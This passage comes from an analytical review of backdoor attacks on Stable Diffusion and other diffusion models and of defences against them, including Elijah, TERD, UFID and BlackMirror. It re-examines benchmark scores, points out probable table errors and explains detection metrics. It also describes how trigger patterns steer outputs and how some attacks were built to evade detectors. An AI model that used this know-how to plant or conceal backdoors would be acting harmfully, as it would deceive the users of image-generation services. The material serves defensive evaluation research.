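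Part of this trade-off arises because failed attacks raise the PSR. Let $k_{\text{hit}}$ be the average share of details kept in pictures that show the target and $k_{\text{miss}}$ the share kept in the others. If every prompt has about the same number of details, then

$$\mathrm{PSR} = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot k_{\text{hit}} + (1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot k_{\text{miss}}$$

The estimates in the table assume that failed pictures keep details about as well as pictures from clean prompts do, so $k_{\text{miss}}$ equals the clean accuracy. For EvilEdit,

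$$k_{\text{hit}} \approx \frac{0.8525 - 0.389\times 0.8301}{0.611} \approx 0.87$$

The combined score is ASR times $k_{\text{hit}}$, so a failed picture scores zero and a successful one scores the share of details it keeps. On this score, EvilEdit now leads clearly, and BadT2I moves from last on ASR to second.

The estimate for BadT2I is imprecise because the attack failed in most of its triggered pictures. If the failed pictures kept every detail, the successful ones would have kept only 56%, but if the failed ones kept 70%, the successful ones would have kept nearly all of them. The exact figure could be calculated from GPT-4o's answers for each picture.

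Rickrolling's PSR of 5.50% also depends on which version of the attack Lin and colleagues chose. The version they list under object replacement replaces the whole prompt, and one that changed only a single object would probably keep far more of the details. The score therefore reflects the choice of target more than any limit on what text-encoder attacks can preserve.

#### A different judge

An image classifier gave EvilEdit a much lower ASR than GPT-4o did (37.1%). The two also disagreed on clean prompts for dogs. The classifier found a dog about equally often in images from all five backdoored models, but GPT-4o scored DreamBooth more than 12 points below the others.

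Both results could be right, since the classifier only checks for a dog, while GPT-4o also checks the rest of the prompt. The DreamBooth model may still draw dogs but get their number, colour or surroundings wrong. Fine-tuning a whole model on a few photographs could easily cause this, and an evaluator who used only the classifier would miss it.

The benchmark has no clean model to compare with, but the textual-inversion model is a good substitute because its backdoor barely changes its clean pictures. Its accuracy is 84.27%. BadT2I, Rickrolling and EvilEdit score at most 1.3 points lower, and DreamBooth scores 13.4 points lower. So GPT-4o's mistakes and the ordinary shortcomings of Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably explain most of the difference between these scores and 100%.

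#### Comparison with other studies

EvilEdit's 61.10% is much lower than the 100% reported in both the SemBD comparison and *PEPPER*'s tests on short prompts. Prompt length may be part of the reason. Longer prompts nearly disabled EvilEdit in *PEPPER*'s tests, and BackdoorDM's prompts have to contain several details for the PSR to measure.

For BadT2I, the original paper gives an ASR for each of the three target types:

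| BadT2I target | ASR, original paper | ASR, BackdoorDM |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | up to 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Object | 73% | 40.3% |
| Style | 75.7% | 91.3% |

The two sources have similar results for patches, which are the easiest target to recognise. BackdoorDM's scores are lower for objects but higher for styles, so a stricter test can't explain both differences. Some of the drop for objects may come from the judge, since GPT-4o can label the target as absent, while the original classifier had to choose between two animals. The particular objects, styles and prompts could also matter.

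### Patches and styles

These are GPT-4o's results for the other two target types on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Target and attack | ASR | PSR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, BadT2I | 99.60% | 89.69% | 84.51% |
| Patch, BiBadDiff | 34.10% | 25.72% | 19.48% |
| Style, Rickrolling | 96.30% | 65.92% | 86.18% |
| Style, BadT2I | 91.30% | 90.68% | 84.82% |

On styles, the two attacks show the same kind of trade-off as on objects. Rickrolling's ASR is five percentage points higher, but its PSR is 25 points lower. The ASR gap is too large to come from the choice of 1,000 pictures alone, though another training run could still change it.

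A single score for Rickrolling or BadT2I would hide how much their results depend on the target. Rickrolling's ASR is almost the same for a style as for a whole prompt, but its PSR is twelve times as high for a style. BadT2I's ASR ranges from 40.3% for an object to 99.6% for a patch. This range is wider than the range between attacks across the five object-replacement entries.

BiBadDiff's lower ASR is unsurprising because its attacker can only alter the training data, while BadT2I's attacker also controls the loss. But its clean accuracy of 19.48% means that the model gets fewer than one in five details right even on ordinary prompts, which a user would notice at once. BiBadDiff fine-tunes on pictures with simple class captions, so the model may have lost much of its ability to follow richer prompts. If so, its PSR of 25.72% is weak evidence about the backdoor's effect, since the clean pictures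 are no better.

The ASR also measures only part of BiBadDiff's effect, since a question about the patch doesn't detect pictures that show only the wrong object. Models poisoned this way can also show "trigger amplification", where the patch appears in a larger share of the generated pictures than of the training pictures. To measure this, an evaluator has to compare the 34.10% with the share of patched training images for the same captions, because even a model that copied its training data faithfully would produce some patches.

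### Weaker attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated eight of the nine text-triggered entries on Stable Diffusion 2.0, leaving out BiBadDiff. All eight had a lower ASR:

| Attack and target | ASR, version 1.5 | ASR, version 2.0 | PSR, version 2.0 | Clean accuracy, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, style | 96.30% | 95.50% | 62.89% | 86.94% |
| BadT2I, style | 91.30% | 89.80% | 91.30% | 88.11% |
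| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 96.80% | 83.70% | 8.53% | 85.19% |
| BadT2I, patch | 99.60% | 67.70% | 67.09% | 90.85% |
| Textual inversion, object | 88.70% | 67.70% | 67.09% | 85.77% |
| EvilEdit, object | 61.10% | 52.60% | 76.60% | 76.60% |
| BadT2I, object | 40.30% | 8.30% | 91.96% | 85.42% |
| DreamBooth, object | 51.30% | 4.40% | 63.93% | 71.27% |

The style attacks hardly changed, while DreamBooth and BadT2I's object attack almost stopped working. Ranking by PSR alone would now put BadT2I's object attack first, with 91.96%, the highest in either version, because its backdoor rarely fires and the pictures still match the prompt.

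These results don't show that Stable Diffusion 2.0 is safer. Its text encoder is different and larger, so learning rates or training lengths that suit version 1.5 may not suit version 2.0. An attacker targeting version 2.0 would adjust them. A fair test would tune each attack with the same effort on both versions and compare the best results.

The table also lists exactly the same ASR (67.70%) and PSR (67.09%) for BadT2I's patch attack and textual inversion. The attacks have little in common, so one pair may be a copying error.

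If so, the patch entry is more likely to be the mistake. On version 1.5, the patch left about 90% of the other details intact, and version 2.0 scores 90.85% on clean prompts. The picture should therefore keep about 90% of its details whether or not the patch appears, so a PSR of 67.09% is hard to explain. The same reasoning predicts a PSR of about 44% for textual inversion. That isn't close to 67.09% either, but textual inversion's PSR should at least rise when the attack fails more often. Without the patch entry, DreamBooth and the object version of BadT2I have the largest drops in ASR.

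EvilEdit's PSR and clean accuracy on version 2.0 are also identical, at 76.60%. EvilEdit is the only attack in the table whose clean accuracy fell between versions, from 83.01%, so the 76.60% figure is worth checking before concluding that the attack damages the newer model more.

### How far the rankings can be trusted

BackdoorDM's shared code base makes comparisons easier, but it doesn't make every condition equal. Lin and colleagues trained TrojDiff for ten times as many epochs as BadDiffusion. Equal numbers of epochs wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since the attacks learn at different speeds. It would be better to give every attack the same amount of tuning, then report its best result and the computing time required.

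The attackers also have different powers, from altering only the training data to controlling the sampler. A ranking by ASR or MSE doesn't account for these powers, which may determine whether an attack is possible in practice.

BackdoorDM tests each target type with only one or a few targets. An attack that turns dogs into cats more often than another attack might do worse with cars and bicycles. The results for BadT2I show how much the target can matter. To test an attack on object replacement in general, an evaluator would need to use a range of similar and dissimilar object pairs and report how much the ASR varies between them.

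The tables also don't show how much scores vary between training runs. With 1,000 pictures per attack, the estimate for one trained network is fairly precise, but a second network trained the same way might score quite differently, and testing more pictures from the first wouldn't reveal that. Three to five runs per attack would give a rough estimate of the variation. This matters most for close results, such as DreamBooth and EvilEdit on version 1.5, which are ten points apart. The gap of more than 56 points between Rickrolling and BadT2I on objects is much less likely to disappear.

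Both versions of Stable Diffusion that BackdoorDM tested date from 2022 and have a single text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and no U-Net, so an attack on one encoder may leave the other two encoding the original prompt as usual, and EvilEdit's formula would need adapting. The benchmark's ranking of attacks may not hold for such models.

Many of these problems can be fixed because Lin and colleagues released their code, the backdoored models and GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each attack. Anyone can check the repeated 67.70% and 67.09% against the logs, or work out how many details are preserved in only the pictures where the attack succeeded. An evaluator can also generate new pictures from the same weights and give them to a different judge, without training the attacks again.

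## How well do Elijah and later defences find and remove noise-triggered backdoors?

A defender can try to detect whether a model has a backdoor, catch triggered noise before the model turns it into a picture, or remove the backdoor from the model. For the first two tasks, evaluators need to measure the share of backdoored models or triggered inputs that the defence catches and the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. For removal, they need to measure how far the triggered outputs move away from the target and how much the quality of clean outputs drops.

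### How Elijah works

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) was the first framework for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The defender has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, the target or the attack.

Elijah begins with trigger inversion, which means reconstructing an unknown trigger from the suspect model. The program adds a candidate pattern $\tau$ to many samples of pure noise and passes them to the network at the noisiest step, $T$. Averaging the network's outputs cancels the random noise and leaves the shift that the pattern causes. The program then adjusts $\tau$ to minimise

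$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\|$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. In other words, it looks for a pattern that shifts the output by half of itself.

A BadDiffusion network does this for its trigger, because its estimate at the noisiest step is the noise plus about half of the trigger. A clean network should instead predict nearly all of its input as noise, including all of $\tau$, because its input at that step is almost pure noise.

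A value of 0.5 is wrong for some other attacks. TrojDiff trains its network to predict the noise with no shift, and a VillanDiffusion network trained for deterministic samplers shifts its estimate by about the whole trigger. An and colleagues tested values from 0 to 1 on a subset of their models and chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection results.

The reconstructed pattern usually differs from the real trigger but still activates the backdoor. These backdoors therefore have imperfect trigger specificity.

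To decide whether the model is backdoored, Elijah generates 16 pictures from noise centred on $\tau$ and computes two features. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left\|x_i-x_j\right\|$$

which is close to 0 if every picture is a copy of the same target. The other feature, total variation, measures how noisy the pictures are. A clean model tends to produce poor, noisy pictures from a shifted input because it never saw such inputs in training. Low values of both features therefore suggest a backdoor.

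If the defender has models with other backdoors, they train a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to separate those models from clean ones. Otherwise, they set a threshold on one of the features so that it flags 5% of known clean models.

### How strong is the evidence for near-perfect detection?

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion) and 13 samplers. The table gives the random forest's accuracy and the relative changes after Elijah's removal step.

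| Attack and model | Detection accuracy | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM | 98.36% | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM | 98.36% | −100% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | −31% |
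| VillanDiffusion, deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | +17% |

The thresholds were almost as accurate, at 92.04% to 100%. The random forest was never trained on the attack it was tested against, so its results are good evidence that the features generalize across the three attacks.

These results are weaker evidence about false alarms. An and colleagues tested all 296 backdoored models but only 20% of the clean ones, about 30. If all the tests were pooled, a detector that flagged every model would be 91% accurate. Even if a detector flagged none of the 30 clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. Separate rates for clean and backdoored models would be more informative than a single accuracy figure.

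The number of samplers also makes the test look broader than it is. Trigger inversion uses only the network, not the sampler, so testing the same weights under another sampler repeats the same search. The detection results for TrojDiff under DDPM and DDIM are identical for the random forest and both thresholds, which suggests they come from the same networks. For VillanDiffusion, eight of the eleven deterministic samplers also have identical removal results.

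The uniformity score has a more basic weakness because it assumes the target is always much the same picture. A TrojDiff backdoor that produces a different horse each time violates this assumption. The paper doesn't break down its TrojDiff results by target, so it's unclear how well Elijah handles such backdoors.

### Removing the backdoor

Elijah's removal step makes a frozen copy of the suspect network, $\epsilon_f$, and trains the original, $\epsilon_\theta$, to minimise

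$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\right\| + \mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\right\| + L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term trains the network to respond to triggered noise as if the trigger weren't there. The second keeps its response to clean noise unchanged, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary training loss on clean images.

An and colleagues first tried removing the backdoor without $L_{\text{clean}}$. After 20 updates, the real trigger no longer worked, but a new round of trigger inversion found another pattern that still produced the target. A zero ASR for the original trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, so evaluators should also run trigger inversion on the repaired model.

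The ordinary loss needs clean pictures, and the defender can use either 10% of the real training data or pictures that the backdoored model generates from clean noise. Both worked equally well in tests. Fine-tuning on the real pictures alone left the ASR close to 100%, while the full method reduced it to 0 within five epochs.

The paper reports an average FID rise of 3%, but this includes the latent model, whose FID fell by 31%. The average rise across the other six rows is 8.5%. The real loss of quality may be larger than these percentages indicate, because An and colleagues computed FID from only 2,048 pictures per model, and small samples inflate FID. If the true FID rose from 10 to 12, the increase would be 20%, but if sampling error added 15 to both scores, the measured increase would be only 8%, from 25 to 27.

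An and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade Elijah. Neither produced a working backdoor.

### TERD's two-stage search

In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to Elijah's fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5, which they describe as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. With the usual noise schedule, their own formula gives about 0.5025 for BadDiffusion at the last noise step, not 1. But they are right that TrojDiff needs a different value, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

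TERD avoids the choice by comparing two noise samples that carry the same candidate trigger $r$. Suppose that the backdoored network outputs the noise plus some unknown multiple $d$ of the trigger. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are its outputs for noise samples $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, then

$$(F_1-\epsilon_1)-(F_2-\epsilon_2) = d\,r - d\,r = 0$$

whatever the value of $d$. TERD searches for a pattern that makes this difference small, with a reward for longer patterns so that the search doesn't settle on a blank one.

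The noisy inputs also depend on the target image, which the defender doesn't know. In the estimation stage, TERD uses only the noisiest steps, where the target has little effect, and replaces the target with random noise. In the refinement stage, it runs a ten-step DDIM sampler from the estimated trigger to get an approximate target, then uses it to improve the trigger estimate at both the noisiest and the cleanest steps. The main experiments used 3,000 rounds of estimation and 1,000 of refinement.

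TERD's model test examines the reconstructed trigger itself instead of the pictures it produces, so the target can be a varied class. For each pixel value, it computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between triggered and clean noise. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the triggered noise, a standard formula gives

$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\gamma^2+r_i^2-1\right)-\ln\gamma$$

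A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average of $D_i$, and a small patch raises its variance. According to Mo and colleagues, the search on a clean model ends close to a blank pattern, so the average and variance both stay low.

TERD tests an input by computing the noise sample's probability under the clean distribution and under the reconstructed triggered distribution. It rejects the sample if the probability is higher under the triggered distribution.

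This doesn't require an accurate reconstruction. Let $r_0$ be the real trigger and $\hat r$ the reconstructed one, and suppose the triggered noise has full strength, as in BadDiffusion. For triggered noise, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|r_0\|^2-\|\hat r-r_0\|^2\right)$$

The test therefore favours the right answer whenever the reconstruction is closer to the real trigger than a blank pattern is, but the margin must be large enough to outweigh random variation.

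### TERD's results and its re-test of Elijah

Mo and colleagues tested TERD on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models for each attack, using six combinations of trigger and target. TERD classified every model correctly and made no mistakes on 50,000 noise samples from the clean or triggered distributions. It also scored 100% on larger images, at poison rates from 2% to 20%, and with triggers from 4 to 14 pixels wide.

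Both stages were necessary for these scores. The trained detector wrongly flagged two thirds of clean models with estimation alone, and missed 22% of backdoored ones with refinement alone. Trigger inversion took 11 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models from scratch. The input test took less than 0.003 seconds.

Elijah did much worse in the same tests. (The paper calls the share of clean models passed the "true positive rate", the reverse of the usual meaning in detection.)

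| Attack | Clean models passed, trained detector | Backdoored models caught, trained detector | Clean models passed, thresholds | Backdoored models caught, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 51.67% | 68% | 21.55% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 60% | 47.50% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62.33% | 50% | 58.33% |

For TrojDiff, Elijah's trained detector flagged every model, clean or not, so its 100% catch rate is worthless. For VillanDiffusion, it flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. (Two of the catch rates, 21.55% and 62.33%, are impossible for exactly 120 models, so they may contain errors.)

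Very different test conditions may explain why these results look incompatible with An and colleagues' accuracies. Mo and colleagues describe a training set of five clean models and 50 with the same BadDiffusion trigger and target, while An and colleagues trained on 80% of their clean models and on backdoors from other attacks. Four of the six TrojDiff settings also had a whole class as the target, which Elijah's uniformity score isn't designed for. The VillanDiffusion tests used EDM, a kind of diffusion model that An and colleagues didn't include.

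The small training set can't explain the poor results with thresholds, because Mo and colleagues set the thresholds using 100 clean models. A threshold designed to flag 5% of clean models should pass about 95% of similar ones, but only 68% passed even in the BadDiffusion test. Either the tested clean models differed from those used to set the thresholds, or the thresholds followed a different rule. The re-test is good evidence that Elijah's detector needs recalibration for new models, but not that its features are useless when calibrated correctly.

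### Why visible noise triggers are easy to detect

A defender can often detect triggered noise without knowing the trigger by computing the noise's squared length, the sum of its squared values. For clean CIFAR-10 noise, this sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 3072}\approx 78$.

TrojDiff with $\gamma = 0.6$ replaces each value with $0.4\,\delta + 0.6\,\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the trigger's value at that position. If every $\delta$ is 1 or −1, the average square is

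$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$$

and the total is about 1,597, with a standard deviation of 39. Greyer triggers give even smaller totals.

| Input | Average squared length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean noise | 3,072 | 78 |
| TrojDiff, $\gamma = 0.6$, trigger values of size 1 | 1,597 | 39 |

The gap is almost 19 standard deviations of clean noise, so rejecting every input with a squared length below 2,500 would practically never cause an error.

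BadDiffusion leaves the noise at full strength, so adding its trigger increases the input's average squared length. A trigger box of 14 by 14 pixels covers 588 values across the three colours. If the trigger raises each value by 1, the average squared length becomes 3,660, which is 7.5 standard deviations above the clean average. A detector with a cutoff of 3,350 would be wrong a few times in 10,000.

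Measuring the length of the noise vector doesn't reveal every visible trigger. Inside TrojDiff's white square, values have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, so their squares average 0.82, compared with 1 for clean noise. The smallest square in An and colleagues' tests, 3 by 3 pixels, has 27 values and reduces the squared length by only about 5. But anyone who looked at those values would notice at once that they are nearly equal. The chance that 27 values of clean noise all fall between 0.5 and 1.3 is less than one in $10^{18}$. Trigger inversion is useful here because it shows the defender which values to check.

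DisDet, a 2024 defence by Sui and colleagues, checks whether an input follows the expected normal distribution. Input tests matter mostly for services that accept noise or pictures from users, since an attacker cannot supply a noise trigger to a service that draws its own noise.

### UFID: detection without the weights

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered a defender who can see only a model's inputs and the pictures it returns. UFID adds a little new noise to each of several copies of an input and generates a picture from each copy. A triggered input should keep producing the target, while a clean one should produce varied pictures.

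UFID uses an image encoder such as CLIP to turn each picture into a vector, then computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It rejects the input if the combined similarity is above a threshold, which the defender sets using a few validation samples.

The table gives the results on the unconditional models. Recall is the share of triggered inputs that were flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that were triggered. AUC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one.

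| Attack and target | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, single image | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, class from the training data | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| TrojDiff, class from outside the training data | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BadDiffusion | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

UFID's scores are lowest when the target is a class from the training data, which is expected because UFID looks for repetition. Guan and colleagues list perfect scores for TERD in every setting, but TERD needs access to the model's weights.

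An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold would separate triggered and clean inputs almost perfectly. UFID's precision and recall are only about 0.94, so the threshold it used must have been in the wrong place. Better calibration might remove many of the errors.

UFID's errors would matter a lot in a real service. If the BadDiffusion test had equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, its precision and recall imply that UFID flagged about 7% of the clean ones. At that rate, if only one request in 10,000 were triggered, UFID would raise about 700 false alarms for each real attack. It also has to generate several images per request. Guan and colleagues found that using four perturbed versions of each request balanced speed and accuracy well.

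The choice of sampler may also affect the test. These experiments used DDPM models, and the DDPM sampler adds fresh noise, so even identical inputs produce different pictures. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM usually turns nearly identical inputs into nearly identical pictures, so clean inputs might also look triggered when the perturbation weight is as small as 0.01, the example in the paper. Running the test with DDIM would show whether this happens.

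Guan and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade UFID. The attack made detection less accurate, but the average MSE between the generated images and the target rose above 0.15, and the images no longer resembled the target.

### Harder triggers

Elijah and TERD both did well against the standard triggers from the original attack papers. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) argues that both become unreliable when the trigger has a complex pattern or the poison rate is low. Its framework, PureDiffusion, combines and extends the two methods.

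Elijah looks for the trigger's shift only at the noisiest step, but the network removes part of the trigger at every step. PureDiffusion uses the shift at many steps, so it needs the shift's expected size at each of them. Truong and Le propose three ways to calculate this size, depending on what the defender knows. A second loss favours patterns that make two denoising runs from different noise change in the same way, since both should move towards the same target. To decide whether the model is backdoored, PureDiffusion examines the reconstructed trigger, as TERD does, and checks whether the generated pictures resemble one another, as Elijah does.

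Truong and Le report near-perfect detection and a large advantage over the earlier defences, particularly for complex triggers. Their criticism about low poison rates conflicts with the earlier papers. Elijah detected BadDiffusion backdoors at every poison rate from 5% to 90%, and TERD scored 100% at 2%. Those tests used simpler triggers, so poison rate may matter only when the pattern is also hard to reconstruct. An evaluator could check this by running all three methods on the same models while varying the pattern and the poison rate separately.

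Truong and Le also object that UFID and DisDet assume a set of candidate triggers is available. This is a limitation for someone inspecting a downloaded model, because UFID can only check inputs it is given, but not for a service that screens live requests, where an attacker supplies the triggered input.

### Results in BackdoorDM

In the February 2025 version of the BackdoorDM benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that TERD detected every triggered input from three attacks. This result agrees with TERD's own paper and the UFID comparison, making it the best-supported result among these defences.

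Elijah's removal results are less consistent. The benchmark reports how much the MSE between triggered outputs and the target rose after removal:

| Attack | MSE before removal | Rise after Elijah | MSE after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A larger rise looks like a better defence, but the possible rise depends on the target. Once the backdoor is gone, triggered noise should produce pictures about as far from the target as a clean model's. If $m_{\text{before}}$ and $m_{\text{after}}$ are the MSEs before and after removal and $m_{\text{clean}}$ is a clean model's MSE on the same triggered noise, then a better measure is

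$$\frac{m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{before}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the outputs are as far from the target as a clean model's.

VillanDiffusion's score would be 1 if the clean model's MSE were 0.16, but only 0.39 if it were 0.36. Both MSEs are plausible, because clean models in the original BadDiffusion experiments had MSEs from 0.106 to 0.338, depending on the target. Without the clean model's MSE, the rise of 0.13 could mean either complete or partial removal.

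Elijah probably disabled the BadDiffusion backdoor completely. It brought the MSE to 0.36, the same value Lin and colleagues got when they switched the benchmark's backdoored model to DDIM, under which this attack is known to fail.

TrojDiff's result is harder to interpret because a fault in the benchmark's sampling or scoring code may explain its unusually high starting MSE. If so, the rise of 0.04 may reflect the fault as much as the defence. The rise is therefore weak evidence against An and colleagues' finding that Elijah reduced TrojDiff's ASR to zero. The two papers also use different measures. A modest rise in MSE can push every picture's error above the cutoff for a successful attack, so the ASR can fall to zero even if the MSE stays below the clean model's.

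MSE also can't distinguish a repaired model from a broken one, since a model that produced only grey blurs would be far from most targets too. Evaluators need to look at the triggered pictures after removal and recompute the FID on clean noise.

### Invisible triggers

BackdoorDM also includes an attack whose noise trigger is invisible to people. Elijah changed the attack's MSE by 0.00, so the defence had no effect, to two decimal places, on how closely the outputs matched the target.

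The 0.00 rise in MSE has two possible explanations. Elijah may have failed to remove a working backdoor, or the attack's MSE may already have been near the clean model's, leaving little for any defence to remove. Measuring a clean model's MSE on the same noise would show which explanation is right.

Truong and Le write that TERD's model test can miss a trigger that resembles ordinary noise, and Guan and colleagues make a similar criticism of DisDet. In TERD's own tests, detection dropped for very faint triggers, but those attacks also severely damaged the models' ordinary pictures, so users would probably have noticed.

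An invisible trigger can be detectable in principle. The backdoored network has to distinguish triggered noise from clean noise, so a detector that knew the pattern could too. The difficulty is reconstructing the pattern from the network's weights. TERD's perfect scores are on visible triggers, so they don't show how often reconstruction would succeed on invisible ones.

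## How well do defences for text-to-image models work, and how are they scored?

A text trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, so tests on the noise can't catch it. A defender can instead check the prompt, the network's internal values or the finished picture. Most published defences flag suspicious prompts. Others reword every prompt to try to break the trigger.

### What each defence looks for

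T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture draws on each token. In an ordinary prompt, the maps for "dog" and "beach" highlight different regions. T2IShield flags a prompt as suspicious when the maps for its tokens become alike, which may happen when a trigger determines the whole picture.

NaviT2I (Zhai et al., 2025) measures how much each token changes the network's neuron activations. A trigger should change them far more than an ordinary word.

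UFID works on prompts much as it does on noise. It varies the prompt slightly, generates several pictures and flags the prompt if the pictures remain similar.

Textual perturbation, a defence by Chew and colleagues (2024), swaps words for synonyms or edits characters, while PEPPER rewrites the whole prompt. Neither checks whether a prompt is suspicious, so both also change prompts that contain no trigger.

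Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, compare the picture with the prompt object by object. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. Any object on only one list is suspicious. But ordinary generators also add trees that nobody asked for, so BlackMirror runs a second check. It deletes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and asks the vision-language model whether each contains the suspicious object. If $\ell^{(i)}_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell^{(i)}_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers on picture $i$, the stability of an added object is

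$$s=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{e^{\ell^{(i)}_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell^{(i)}_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell^{(i)}_{\text{no}}}}$$

For a missing object, BlackMirror averages the probability of "no". It flags the prompt if any object's stability exceeds 0.999, which requires near-certainty on all five pictures. It uses similar checks for patches and styles. On average, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts without the second check and 15% with it.

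The defence in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, from September 2026, is called NDDL. Its developers wanted a detector that doesn't depend on any one sign of a backdoor, so they modelled normal behaviour instead. At each denoising step $t$, NDDL summarises the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise in a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$. The error is

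$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\left\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

NDDL averages this error over five-step windows and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole run would dilute a brief disturbance.

T2IShield, NaviT2I and NDDL need access to the model's internals. UFID and BlackMirror need only the images it generates, so people who use a model through a commercial service can also use them.

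### How rare triggers change the score

The true positive rate is another name for recall, and the false positive rate is the share of clean prompts that a detector flags. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are triggered:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

AUROC, or AUC for short, is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, so it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Random guessing gives 50%.

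Precision and F1 also depend on how common triggers are. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is triggered, and the detector has a true positive rate $h$ and a false positive rate $f$, then

$$P=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table shows how a detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would perform on a million prompts.

| | Half are triggered | One in 10,000 is triggered |
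|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 500,000 | 100 |
| Triggered prompts caught | 475,000 | 95 |
| False alarms | 25,000 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 0.19% |
| F1 | 95% | 0.38% |

Both columns use the same detector, but when triggers are rare, only about one alarm in 500 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. By the rule of three, showing a rate this low would take about 32,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

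The main comparisons of 2026 use test sets in which about half the prompts are triggered. This is an efficient way to estimate true and false positive rates, but the resulting precision and F1 don't apply to a service where triggers are rare, and can even rank detectors in the wrong order. In Li and colleagues' tests, BlackMirror had an average recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 15.1%, compared with 84.8% and 9.3% for NaviT2I, and BlackMirror had the higher F1. If only one prompt in 10,000 were triggered, BlackMirror's precision would be 0.06% and NaviT2I's 0.09%, so NaviT2I would have the higher F1.

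How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does after an alarm. Blocking 5% of clean prompts would annoy a lot of users, while generating a second picture from a reworded prompt would take only some extra computing time. A detector that identifies the suspicious token is also more useful than its precision suggests. If 95 alarms flag the same zero-width space and the false alarms are spread over thousands of ordinary words, the defender can still find the trigger.

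### Why prompt-image similarity misses subtle backdoors

The CLIP score seems to offer a simple detector, since a backdoored picture shouldn't match its prompt. Li and colleagues tested this idea as a baseline. They measured the average similarity between prompts and pictures, with and without the trigger:

| Attack and target | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 32% |
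| Textual inversion, dog to cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 33% |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | 21% |
| EvilEdit, dog to cat | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | 13% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 9% |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 5% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.5% |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.1% |

VillanDiffusion replaces the whole image, so hardly any of it matches the prompt. When BadT2I turns a dog into a cat, other details, such as the snow, a fence or the colour of the fur, can still match the prompt.

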